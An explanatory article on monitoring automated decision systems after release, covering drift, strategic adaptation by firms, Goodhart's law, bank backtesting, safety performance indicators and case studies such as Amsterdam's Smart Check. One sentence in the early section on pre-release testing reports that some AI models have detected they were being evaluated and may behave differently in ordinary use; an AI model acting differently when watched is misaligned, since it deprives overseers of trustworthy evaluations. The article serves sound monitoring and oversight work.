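# Monitoring automated decision systems after release: what to measure, and how to detect adaptation by firms and by the systems themselves

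## What monitoring after release involves

An automated decision system is software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people, firms or prices. Lenders use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sift CVs, and insurers to approve or refuse claims. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring a system and its effects after release, once its decisions affect real cases. The provider, which builds the system or puts it on the market, usually shares this work with the deployer, which uses the system to decide cases.

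Governments disagree about how much human involvement stops software from counting as an automated decision system. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes even software that produces a summary for an official to read before deciding, as well as systems of hand-written rules with no machine learning. A simple check that an applicant is over 18, where a regulation sets that age, does not count because it does not replace anyone's judgment.

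California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, uses a narrower definition that covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decisionmaking. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the test for real human involvement, which requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Anyone monitoring a system can roughly measure this involvement by counting how often reviewers depart from the output, since an employee who signs 200 recommendations an hour and never changes one has left the decision to the software.

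### Why a test before release is not enough

Before release, a provider typically runs the system on past cases and compares its answers with the known outcomes. The result holds for those cases and that version of the software, before anyone had a reason to react to the system's decisions. A larger test would narrow the margin of error but would still cover only past cases.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that most such tests take place in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. Many AI systems can also give different answers to the same input. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. The report focuses mainly on generative AI, and the last two concerns hardly apply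 to a fixed scoring formula.

A fixed formula can still go out of date. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, which covers only predictive medical models, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how performance declines as patients, equipment and clinical practice change, and how clinicians may notice only after harm has occurred. They cite a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release, and carrying out such a plan is harder than writing one.

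### An invented insurer

This example and its figures are invented. A health insurer buys a tool that decides 20,000 treatment requests a month. The tool refuses 20% of them, or 4,000, and approves the rest. Each month the insurer has clinicians review a random 2% of the refusals, or 80 files. At release, the clinicians found that 10% of the refusals they reviewed were wrong, or about 8 files a month.

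If the sample is representative, the tool wrongly refuses about 400 requests a month, and the reviewers find 8 of them. The review covers only refusals, so the 10% figure would stay the same however many of the 16,000 approvals were mistaken.

That 10% is a baseline, the value the insurer should expect to keep seeing if what it believed about the tool at release is still true.

### Four things that can change

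The cases can change. Write $x$ for the contents of a request and $y$ for the correct answer to it. The mix of requests and correct answers is then

$$p(x,y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ describes which requests arrive and $p(y \mid x)$ describes how often approval is the correct answer to a request of a given kind. Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how those cases relate to their outcomes. Dolin and colleagues separate three forms of it:

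- In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. The insurer signs up an employer with an older workforce, and requests for hip replacements go up.
- In concept drift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes and $p(x)$ does not. A new clinical guideline recommends a treatment for patients who would not have qualified for it last year.
- In label shift, the share of cases with each correct answer changes, while the cases with a given answer look the same as before. Their example is the seasonal rise and fall of flu.

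The insurer can observe $p(x)$ directly from incoming requests, but to learn about $p(y \mid x)$ it needs someone to judge individual cases. Concept drift can therefore go unnoticed for months if the distribution of requests doesn't change.

The people and firms subject to the system, or to the rules around it, can also change what they do. Suppose clinics discover that requests containing the phrase "conservative treatment failed" are usually approved. Soon the phrase appears in nearly every file, and the tool can no longer use it to distinguish between patients. This is strategic adaptation, a change in a firm's conduct or reporting made in response to a rule, measure or inspection. It can be honest, and perhaps beneficial, as when a clinic starts trying physiotherapy first because the tool approves surgery only afterwards. The insurer may also adapt once a regulator starts monitoring its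 figures.

The system also changes when the provider releases a new version or retrains the model on recent data, or when the insurer moves the score below which the tool refuses. The Government of Canada requires a new assessment when a department upgrades a system's analytical capabilities or applies it to a different population, but exempts security patches and any retraining that doesn't significantly affect those capabilities. The exemption is reasonable, but someone has to measure the retrained system to know whether it qualifies.

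Finally, a system's decisions change the data that people later use to judge it or train its successor, an effect called performativity. Suppose the tool refuses a back-pain programme so often that clinics stop asking for it. A year later, the insurer's records contain hardly any patients who completed the programme, so a new version trained on those records has almost no evidence of whether the programme works. Decisions can also change outcomes while the mix of cases stays the same, as when a patient gets worse because the tool refused treatment. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls this narrower case outcome performativity.

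Predictions are performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) write that this effect was well studied in policy-making but had been neglected in supervised learning, where systems learn from cases with known answers. They warn that performativity, when ignored, looks like ordinary drift, to which the routine response is retraining. Retraining then gives the system more data shaped by its own decisions.

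Performativity and strategic adaptation overlap, and the clinics' stock phrase is an example of both. Perdomo and colleagues treat the gaming of a classifier by the people it classifies as a special case of their theory. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), research on strategic behaviour starts from what the affected parties want, whereas research on performative prediction sets their motives aside and assumes that the data respond smoothly. The first approach suggests that monitors ask who gains from a shift in the figures, but monitors who ask only that will miss a feedback loop that nobody intended.

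All four changes can look the same on a chart. If the refusal rate climbs from 20% to 25%, the new employer's staff may be sending different requests, or clinics may be submitting weaker ones in the hope of approval. A software update might have made the tool stricter, or patients refused in the spring may be applying again.

### Who monitors, and what each can see

Regulations and standards mostly place the main responsibility for monitoring on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy a system, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes. Each of these organisations works with the operational data it holds, which is only part of the total.

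The provider has the code, training data, test results and version history. It may also serve a dozen insurers and so be able to spot a fault that appears at all of them. But it does not normally learn what happened to a refused patient unless an insurer reports it. The EU's AI Act reflects this dependence, since the provider's monitoring under the Act collects data that "may be provided by deployers", as *The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes it.

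The deployer has the requests, the decisions, the appeals and, eventually, the patients' later medical claims. It usually knows the tool only through the tool's outputs. *The Law of Stop* proposes giving deployers access to the provider's documented testing procedures. A large customer can negotiate for more access. When a Canadian federal department uses proprietary software for its decisions, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires the government to keep the right to test the software and bring in outside reviewers when an audit or investigation calls for it.

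In health care, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. Developers track drift and stability, adopting organisations monitor the safety of clinical work, and data silos hinder monitoring across organisations. Without shared data, a fault that causes three odd refusals a month at each of ten insurers may look like noise to each insurer.

A regulator can compare those ten insurers and receives complaints and incident reports from outside them, but the firms compile most of the information it sees. An outside auditor can open individual files and ask for tests, but usually only for a limited time. A participant in one of the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that third-party evaluations are "often one-off events". Auditors also rely on what the firm tells them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes an interview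 guide in which the assessor asks deployers how they monitor performance, how they chose their metrics and how they documented the process, but the assessor can check little of this if nobody wrote anything down.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* therefore recommends that users, researchers and public incident databases contribute as well. The refused patient often knows best what the refusal led to, but cannot know about the other 399.

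The monitoring categories used by Rao and colleagues range from whether a system still works as intended to its large-scale impacts, and no single party is well placed to cover them all. The deployer has the best view of the decisions but may have the weakest motive to examine them. An insurer, for example, saves money on every wrong refusal that nobody contests, at least for a while.

### What "real time" means

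"Does continuous really mean continuous?" asked another participant in the NIST workshops. It depends on what the monitor is waiting for. Inputs and decisions are visible within seconds. Whether a decision was right may take weeks or years to emerge, and Dolin and colleagues describe true outcomes after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". For the invented insurer the delays might look like this:

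| What the insurer learns | When |
|---|---|
| The contents of a request and the tool's decision | Within seconds |
| A large jump in the refusal rate | Within a day |
| The clinicians' verdict on a sampled refusal | After some weeks |
| The result of an appeal, if the patient makes one | After weeks or months |
| The effect of a refusal on the patient's health | After months or years, if ever |

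A dashboard that refreshes every second is a real-time monitor for the top row only.

The number of cases matters as much as the waiting. If requests arrive evenly over 20 working days, the tool refuses about 200 of 1,000 each day, and chance typically moves that count up or down by about 13. A jump to 250 would be noticeable the same day. But if the refusal rate stays the same and the share of refusals that are wrong rises from 10% to 15%, the expected number of wrong refusals in the monthly sample rises only from 8 to 12. Even if the share had stayed at 10%, chance would produce 12 or more in about one month in ten.

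An insurer that investigates whenever the count reaches 12 should therefore expect roughly one false alarm a year, meaning a signal of change when nothing relevant has changed. If it raises the threshold, it will investigate less often but have a longer detection delay, which is the time (or number of cases) between a change and the alarm it causes. At an error rate of 15%, the tool wrongly refuses 600 requests a month instead of 400, so in each month of delay another 200 patients are denied a treatment they should have had.

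### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a regulator worries about wrong refusals and starts to track the insurer's refusal rate, which is easy to collect and immediately available. The insurer then relabels 1,000 of its 4,000 monthly refusals as "returned for further information". The refusal rate falls from 20% to 15%, but no more patients are treated than before.

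Deliberate gaming is only one way for a measure to fail. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following Manheim and Garrabrant, and the insurer could meet all of them:

- Regressional: the measure tracks the goal imperfectly. If the insurer tries five versions of the tool and keeps the one with the fewest wrong refusals in its sample, it has partly selected for luck.
- Extremal: pressure pushes the measure into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Few successful appeals may be a good sign, whereas none at all may mean that patients cannot find the form.
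- Causal: the measure and the goal moved together without one causing the other, so that acting on the measure leaves the goal where it was. Careful insurers may happen to write long refusal letters, but longer letters will not make a careless insurer careful.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure, as in the relabelling above.

The damage depends on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the distribution of the gap determines which form applies, and that a long-tailed distribution, in which very large gaps are not so rare, makes the law more likely to apply. Roughly, the highest scores then come from cases where the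 measure diverges from the goal.

The evidence that a monitoring measure works usually comes from a period when nobody gained by influencing it. Once the measure has consequences, people can gain by influencing it. Participants in the NIST workshops named this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a major challenge, along with the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easiest to get. The two problems can occur together because figures available within seconds, such as the refusal rate, can also be among the easiest for a firm to change. The random clinical review is slower, but harder to influence by relabelling if the sample includes requests "returned for further information". However, the insurer could still influence the results because it draws the sample and pays the clinicians.

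## Write down what was assumed at release, as checks that can fail

Suppose the insurer's board approved the tool after reading that it was accurate, that trained staff supervised it and that patients could appeal. The insurer could collect figures for years without contradicting these claims, because nobody wrote down how accurate the tool had to be, how often staff should step in or how many appeals to expect. If the share of refusals that are wrong rises from 10% to 15%, a manager who wants to keep the tool can point out that 85% are still right.

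Each of the board's reasons was a release-time assumption, meaning a claim about the system, its users or its setting that the approval depended on. The insurer should turn these claims into checks before the first live figures arrive, because afterwards everyone will know which limits the tool would pass and will be tempted to choose one of those.

### From an approval document to a list

Whoever draws up the list can take the approval document one sentence at a time and ask what figure would show that the sentence was false. If no figure could, the sentence needs rewriting until one can, or the board needs some other way to check it. Each assumption then gets five entries:

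- a measure, which is the figure to collect
- a baseline
- a tolerance, which is how far the figure may stray from the baseline before somebody has to act
- a check date
- an owner, a named person who looks at the figure on that date and answers for it

Many organisations already have rules like this, but often only one person knows them. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) reviews 94 studies of how organisations monitor machine-learning systems. It describes engineers who set limits by their own judgment, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent, and who often record them only in Slack conversations or personal notes. Once such an engineer leaves, nobody knows why the limit was ten percent and not five, so the list should also give the reason for each tolerance.

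The last two entries are easy to leave blank. Rao and colleagues list who should monitor and how often among the field's unsettled questions. An insurer only has to answer them for itself, by putting a name and a date beside each line.

Leest and colleagues also distinguish checking whether the conditions during development still hold from checking whether the system has the effect its owners wanted. A list needs both kinds of check, because the mix of requests can shift without harming anyone, and the tool can start to fail while the mix stays the same.

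### Four assumptions for the insurer

The figures here are again invented.

| Assumption | Measure | Baseline | Tolerance | Check date | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests resemble those in the test | Share from patients over 65 | 30% | At most 35% | 10th of each month | Head of data |
| Refusals are mostly right | Wrong refusals among 80 reviewed | 8 | At most 11 | End of the following month | Medical director |
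| Staff correct the tool's mistakes | Decisions overruled out of 1,000 read | 50 | 30 to 70 | 10th of each month | Head of claims |
| Wrongly refused patients appeal | Successful appeals as a share of estimated wrong refusals | 25% | At least 20% | 30 June each year | Complaints manager |

With 20,000 requests a month, chance moves the share of older patients by only about 0.3 percentage points. A tolerance based on chance alone would therefore raise an alarm over changes that hardly matter. The insurer can work backwards from the harm instead. Suppose 17% of refusals are wrong for patients over 65 and 7% for everyone else, and that older patients make up the same share of refusals as of requests. At the baseline mix the overall figure is

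$$0.30 \times 17\% + 0.70 \times 7\% = 10\%.$$

If the share of older patients rises to 35%, the overall figure becomes 10.5%, or 20 more wrong refusals a month, even though the tool has become no worse for either group. By setting the tolerance at 35%, the insurer decides to accept up to 20 extra wrong refusals a month from this cause before it investigates.

The accuracy check is the clinicians' monthly review, with the same trigger of 12 wrong refusals as before.

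The overruling check has an upper and a lower limit. Staff read 1,000 of the tool's decisions each month before the letters go out, and during a trial they overruled 50. A count above 70 suggests that the tool has got worse or that staff have become stricter with it. A count below 30 could mean that the tool makes fewer mistakes or that staff have stopped reading. If overruling halves while the clinicians still find about 8 wrong refusals in 80 in their review, staff are probably signing whatever the tool produces.

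Appeals matter because the board accepted some wrong refusals on the understanding that patients could get them reversed. Suppose successful appeals correct 100 wrong refusals a month, a quarter of the estimated 400. Once this baseline is written down, the board can see that appeals leave about 300 wrong refusals a month uncorrected, which it may not have realised when it approved the system.

The number of appeals alone is a poor measure because it falls both when the tool improves and when patients give up. Dividing by the estimated number of wrong refusals separates the two, but that estimate comes from a small sample. Even over a full year, with 96 wrong refusals among 960 reviewed files, chance could put the result anywhere between about 21% and 31%, and a monthly result would mostly reflect chance.

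The owner of a check should be able to act on a bad figure and should not benefit when the figure looks good. For example, a manager whose budget benefits from refusals is a poor choice to own the accuracy check.

### Value-at-risk backtesting

Bank supervisors have the most developed precedent for this kind of check. A bank's value at risk is the amount it estimates its daily trading loss will not exceed on, say, 99% of days. That percentage is the model's coverage. If a bank estimates €10 million and loses €12 million the next day, the supervisor counts an exception.

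The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, set out the method in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the latest twelve months, or about 250 trading days. A correct model with 99% coverage should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. The model is in the green zone with 0 to 4 exceptions, the yellow zone (now "amber") with 5 to 9, and the red zone with 10 or more.

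If the days are independent of one another, the probability of staying green with true coverage $c$ is

$$P(\text{green}) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k} (1-c)^k\, c^{250-k}.$$

For $c = 0.99$ this comes to 89.2%, so a correct model leaves the green zone in about 11% of samples. For $c = 0.97$ it comes to 12.8%, so a model that produces three times as many exceptions as it should still has about a 13% chance of passing. Tables in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* give the rest:

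| True coverage | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If trading results follow a normal distribution, a bank whose estimate of its 99% loss covers only 97% of days is underestimating that loss by about a fifth.

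The model in the 98% row has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays green almost half the time. A correct model is only about twice as likely to get a green result, so green is weak evidence that a model is correct. The Committee chose three zones because it found no single limit that would rarely reject correct models and also rarely accept incorrect ones. In the yellow zone, the count alone isn't enough to judge the model, so the supervisor asks for more information.

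By the same arithmetic, the insurer's accuracy check would often miss a serious decline, even with a baseline and an owner. If 15% of refusals are wrong, the clinicians would still count 11 or fewer in about 45% of months, and the insurer would miss the decline. It could pool three months of reviews (240 files) and investigate at 31 wrong refusals. That would give a false alarm in about one quarter in twelve and miss the same decline in about one quarter in six, but a decline that began in January might go unnoticed until April. A larger monthly sample would avoid the delay but take more of the clinicians' time.

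Anyone who sets a tolerance should therefore work out how often a system bad enough to worry about would pass. Such a system is more likely to pass when the check counts rare events, because there are few of them to count. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors also test each trading desk at 97.5% coverage, where a correct model should produce about 6 exceptions a year. The insurer might likewise count minor errors in refusal letters as well as wrong refusals, if the two tend to rise together.

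Three of the Committee's other rules would suit the insurer too. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank cannot improve its result by losing records. The bank must document and explain every exception. In the 1996 framework, the burden is on a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model is sound. Applied to the insurer, these rules would require the medical director to explain a count of 12, and a file that the clinicians never reviewed would count as a wrong refusal.

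Under the current rules, the multiplier that helps determine a bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red, and the supervisor may forbid the model. This gives banks a reason to improve their models but also to influence the count, and some have underreported their risk.

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. In a market crisis, one cause can produce several exceptions within days, and the Committee accepts that this might, very rarely, put an accurate model in the red zone. The insurer has the same problem if the tool misreads one new guideline and repeats the mistake in five of the sampled files.

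### Safety performance indicators

Backtesting checks one claim about one model, but the makers of a self-driving car rely on many claims. They set these out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the car is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, also requires them to connect that argument to data from the road through safety performance indicators.

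In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), Philip Koopman, an engineer who works on autonomous vehicle safety, and his colleague Aaron Kane define a safety performance indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case that becomes false when the measurement crosses the threshold. Cornering smoothness is an ordinary performance indicator, because passengers care about it but no safety claim need depend on it. Knowing that a camera misses 1% of objects does not yet give a safety performance indicator either, because nobody can tell whether 1% is good enough without knowing what the other sensors detect.

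By this definition, most figures on a typical dashboard are not checks. The insurer's 20% refusal rate becomes a check only when somebody writes down which claim it supports and at what value that claim fails.

Crossing a threshold does not always show that a claim is false, because it can happen by chance. Koopman and Kane describe a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. One such incident does not refute the claim, because it may be the one the safety case allows. The makers have to look at the whole fleet's history, which is much the same problem as counting a bank's exceptions.

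*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains how UL 4600 divides indicators by timing. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators, such as a car's emergency systems activating unexpectedly, are supposed to give warning before anyone is hurt. The standard does not allow makers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also recommends comparing the leading indicators' predictions with the harm later recorded, and adjusting the leading indicators accordingly.

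For the insurer, the rate at which staff overrule the tool is a leading indicator, and successful appeals are a lagging one. If appeals double after a year in which the overruling rate did not change, the overruling check is not giving early warning. The standard also has makers record which version of the product each measurement came from and reconsider the indicators when they update the software. Without the version number, the insurer might compare this month's tool with a baseline from a version it no longer uses.

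### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to pick out welfare applications to investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which republishes an article from MIT Technology Review, describes a model trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applicants on 15 characteristics, from which the city excluded gender, nationality and age.

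The city also chose a measure of fairness in advance: the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the results in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Much of the gap disappeared after the city gave some training cases more weight than others.

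The city then published its expectations in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. It claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, that the model was better than staff at judging which applications needed investigation, and that fewer people would face unnecessary checks. The city attached no numbers to these claims, but live results could contradict all of them.

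They did so within months. In a 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. (Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June to August, the city to April to July.) The model was 22% more likely to flag a woman wrongly than a man. It also wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original bias. It sent more people for investigation, although it was meant to send fewer. Internal tests had suggested a 20% gain in accuracy, but in the pilot the model was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. The city ended the project in November 2023.

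The fewer people the model wrongly flagged, the more easily chance could explain the 22% gap. With 800 men and 800 women, a gap of this size could easily be luck if the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, but luck would be an unlikely explanation if it wrongly flagged 30%. If the city had agreed a tolerance before the pilot, it would have had to do this calculation and perhaps plan for more applications.

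The assumption that live applications would resemble the training cases looked doubtful before the pilot began. Investigators had found more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A written check of this assumption would have failed as soon as anyone compared those percentages. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the mismatch helps explain why the model flagged too many people, and that a higher threshold could have fixed the problem. It found the reversed bias harder to explain.

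The claim about equal treatment compared the model with caseworkers, who also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. A comparison with another process can be tested only while that process keeps running, and here the city needed to know what caseworkers would have done with the same applications. According to the MIT Technology Review article, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare them. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot revealed unequal treatment but not whether the model was worse than the caseworkers.

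The evidence also has a weakness. Privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records, so officials ran the newsroom's tests and returned totals. They could not fully reproduce some of their own earlier results.

### The Epic sepsis model

Amsterdam collected its own evidence before release, but a buyer often relies on the seller's. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, provided hospitals with a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside validation of the model, using patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They found that it was considerably worse at identifying who would develop sepsis than Epic had reported.

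Hospitals that trusted those figures assumed the figures would hold for their own patients and definition of sepsis. They could have tested this on past records before switching on the alerts. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data, so the 2021 result does not show how the current version performs. Hospitals that train the model locally still need a local baseline, because each then has, in effect, a model that nobody has tested elsewhere.

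### What a list cannot catch

A check can reveal bias only against the groups it covers. Lighthouse Reports found that Smart Check also wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that the gap had grown when the city corrected for nationality. A spokesperson later said the city's bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

Checking more groups helps only up to a point. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes. Each division makes the groups smaller, until they have too few people to distinguish bias from chance. Each extra check also makes a false alarm more likely.

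A claim can also be false while its measure stays within tolerance. Ratiu and colleagues point out that an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can be false, and that a large safety case has too many claims to cover them all with indicators.

Some objections cannot be met by setting a tolerance. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee that included welfare recipients, told the city in 2022 to abandon the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council objected to any profiling of applicants, so better figures from the pilot would not have answered its objection.

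For the gaps that measurement can fill, Ratiu and colleagues propose checks on the list itself. One is to check for losses that occur when no lower-level indicator has crossed its threshold. Suppose the insurer's tool approves an unnecessary operation and the patient suffers complications. All four checks could be within tolerance that month, because none concerns approvals. The insurer should record the case as a failure of the list, add a fifth assumption, and have clinicians review a sample of the 16,000 approvals as well.

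## Choose the measures and keep the records

The insurer's four checks test particular claims, but they leave much of a request's path unmeasured. After a clinic sends a request, the tool scores it and decides, a staff member may read the decision, and the patient may appeal. The effect on the patient's health comes later. The table below lists these steps in order, with invented figures. The last column gives one way each figure could improve while patients get the same or worse service.

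| Measure | Baseline | Available | What it misses | How it can improve without better service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs: requests with an empty required field | 4% | Within seconds | Fields that are full but wrong | Clerks enter a default value |
| Scores: requests within 5 points of the refusal line | 8% | Within seconds | Whether the line is in the right place | The provider stretches the scale, so fewer scores fall near the line |
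| Decisions: requests refused | 20% | Within a day | Whether the refusals are right | The tool approves a cheaper treatment than the doctor requested |
| Human review: decisions overruled out of 1,000 read | 50 | By the 10th of the next month | Mistakes that staff share with the tool | Managers tell staff to overrule about 50 |
| Appeals: appeals per 100 refusals | 6 | After weeks or months | Patients who give up | Staff log appeals as enquiries |
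| Outcomes: refused patients admitted as emergencies within 90 days | 2% | After three months or more | Slower harm | The sickest patients switch insurers |
| Groups: gap between over-65s and others in the share of refusals that are wrong | 10 points | After about a year | Groups the insurer does not record | The tool makes more mistakes about younger patients |

### Inputs, scores and decisions

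Input measures come first because they need only the request. They quickly reveal a broken form or a change in the mix of patients, but they are less effective at finding a field that is filled in incorrectly. Suppose a laboratory switches its glucose results from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre. A reading of 126 becomes 7, and the tool no longer identifies a patient with diabetes, even though every field is filled in and the software reports no error. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) call such faults silent failures in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources. Checking each field against a permitted range would catch this fault.

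Scores show how close the tool came to deciding the other way. At baseline, 1,600 requests a month fall within five points of the refusal line. If that number doubles, a small adjustment to the line will change the result for twice as many patients, even if the refusal rate has not yet changed.

Prediction drift is a shift in a system's scores or decisions. Naveed and colleagues point out that a monitor can observe it without knowing any correct answers, but that it does not by itself show that performance has got worse. Suppose clinics start sending the insurer 1,000 extra requests a month for cosmetic surgery, which the policy excludes, and the tool correctly refuses them all. The refusal rate rises from 20% to nearly 24%. The number of wrong refusals stays at 400, so the share of refusals that are wrong falls from 10% to 8%. Concept drift can raise that share even when the scores and the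 refusal rate do not change.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier review by some of the same researchers (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), explains that organisations use drift as a stand-in for performance when they lack correct answers to check against. Drift is a good reason to review some files, but the insurer needs the clinicians' verdicts on them before it can say that the tool has got worse.

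A buyer of monitoring software should also ask how well it works. In the 2026 review, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and only nine report an evaluation in live use. Many of the sources are the tools' own websites.

### Human review, appeals and outcomes

The overruling count misses any mistake that staff share with the tool. To test more directly whether staff still form their own view, the insurer can hide the tool's answer in 100 of the 1,000 decisions that staff read each month. If they reach a different answer from the tool in 15% of those cases, but overrule it in only 5% of the others, they are probably deferring to it. The test takes extra staff time, because cases take longer to read without the tool's answer.

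Appeals and complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, because patients describe the problem in their own words. But it is hard to know how well the patients who complain represent the rest. A participant in one of the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. The report also cites research finding that some people don't report problems because they consider it too much trouble, and others because they don't know they can. If the insurer rewrites its refusal letters to explain the right to appeal, appeals will probably rise. A manager with a target for reducing appeals would then have a reason to bring back the old letter.

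Health outcomes are closest to what patients care about, but they are slow to appear and hard to interpret. If 2% of refused patients have an emergency admission within 90 days, some of them would have had one even with the treatment. Comparing them with approved patients doesn't show how many, because the two groups had different conditions to begin with. The insurer should at least report how many refused patients it lost track of, since the emergency rate falls when seriously ill patients leave and their admissions go uncounted.

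### Effects on groups

The overall figure of 10% for wrong refusals does not show that the rate is 17% for patients over 65 and 7% for everyone else. One month's review is too small to measure that difference reliably. It contains about 24 refusals of older patients and 56 of younger ones, with roughly four wrong refusals in each group, so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. A year of reviews reduces the margin to about 5 points.

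The insurer should publish both rates as well as the gap. If the share of wrong refusals among younger patients rose to 17%, the gap would disappear, but the tool would wrongly refuse another 280 people a month.

There are also several ways to measure the gap between groups. *Demographic parity* compares how often the tool approves each group. *Equal opportunity* compares how often it approves the people in each group who qualify. If one group submits weaker requests, equal opportunity is the fairer measure of the tool, but somebody has to establish who qualifies. For the insurer, this is another reason to have clinicians review approvals as well as refusals.

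*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026), a study of fairness monitoring in hiring, concludes that nobody could label all the candidates on a large recruitment site by hand. The site can use an algorithm's matching scores instead, but those scores may build bias into the definition of a qualified candidate. The study also recommends calculating two averages, one weighting every applicant equally and the other weighting every company or department equally. With only the first, one large employer that treats a group well can hide several small ones that do not.

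### Comparing groups without pooling sensitive data

The insurer already knows its patients' ages but may not know their ethnicity, and many patients would not want it to. By default, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, prohibits organisations from processing such data. Explicit consent is one exception, but it must be freely given, which is doubtful when the organisation asking for it also decides whether the person gets a job.

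The AI Act lets providers use sensitive data to find bias while building and testing a high-risk system. He and colleagues interpret the Act as not extending that permission to monitoring after release, even though it requires such monitoring. They expected the amendments then under negotiation to leave this gap in place.

Their proposal uses multiparty computation, in which several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their data. After the hiring decision, the candidate visits a page run by an independent third party, such as a research centre, and may state their ethnicity there. The third party adds a random number to the coded answer, sends the result to the company, keeps the negative of the random number and deletes the original answer. The company and the third party each hold one share, which is meaningless without the other.

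A simplified version for the insurer shows how the shares produce a total. Suppose a university acts as the third party and records a 1 for patients in a particular ethnic group and a 0 for others. The tool refused these three patients:

| Patient | In the group | Random number | Insurer's share | University's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 58 | 59 | −58 |
| B | 0 | 23 | 23 | −23 |
| C | 1 | 71 | 72 | −71 |
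| Total | 2 | | 154 | −152 |

The insurer tells the university which case numbers to add up, and each party reveals only its total. The difference, 154 − 152 = 2, is the number of group members the tool refused, and neither party learns which two they were. In practice, the random numbers come from a range so large that a share gives no clue to the answer. The parties should publish totals only for large groups, because a total of 3 here would have shown that the tool refused every member.

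The hiring version handles several groups at once by testing within the joint calculation whether a candidate's code matches a given group. It also creates a dummy share for everyone who declines to answer, so the company cannot tell who took part.

InfoJobs, a Spanish recruitment site whose employees co-wrote the study, tried the method on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024. The process took about 46 minutes, fast enough for a daily or monthly check. However, InfoJobs simulated the third party internally and used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to provide. The trial therefore does not show whether candidates would give their ethnicity to an outside body.

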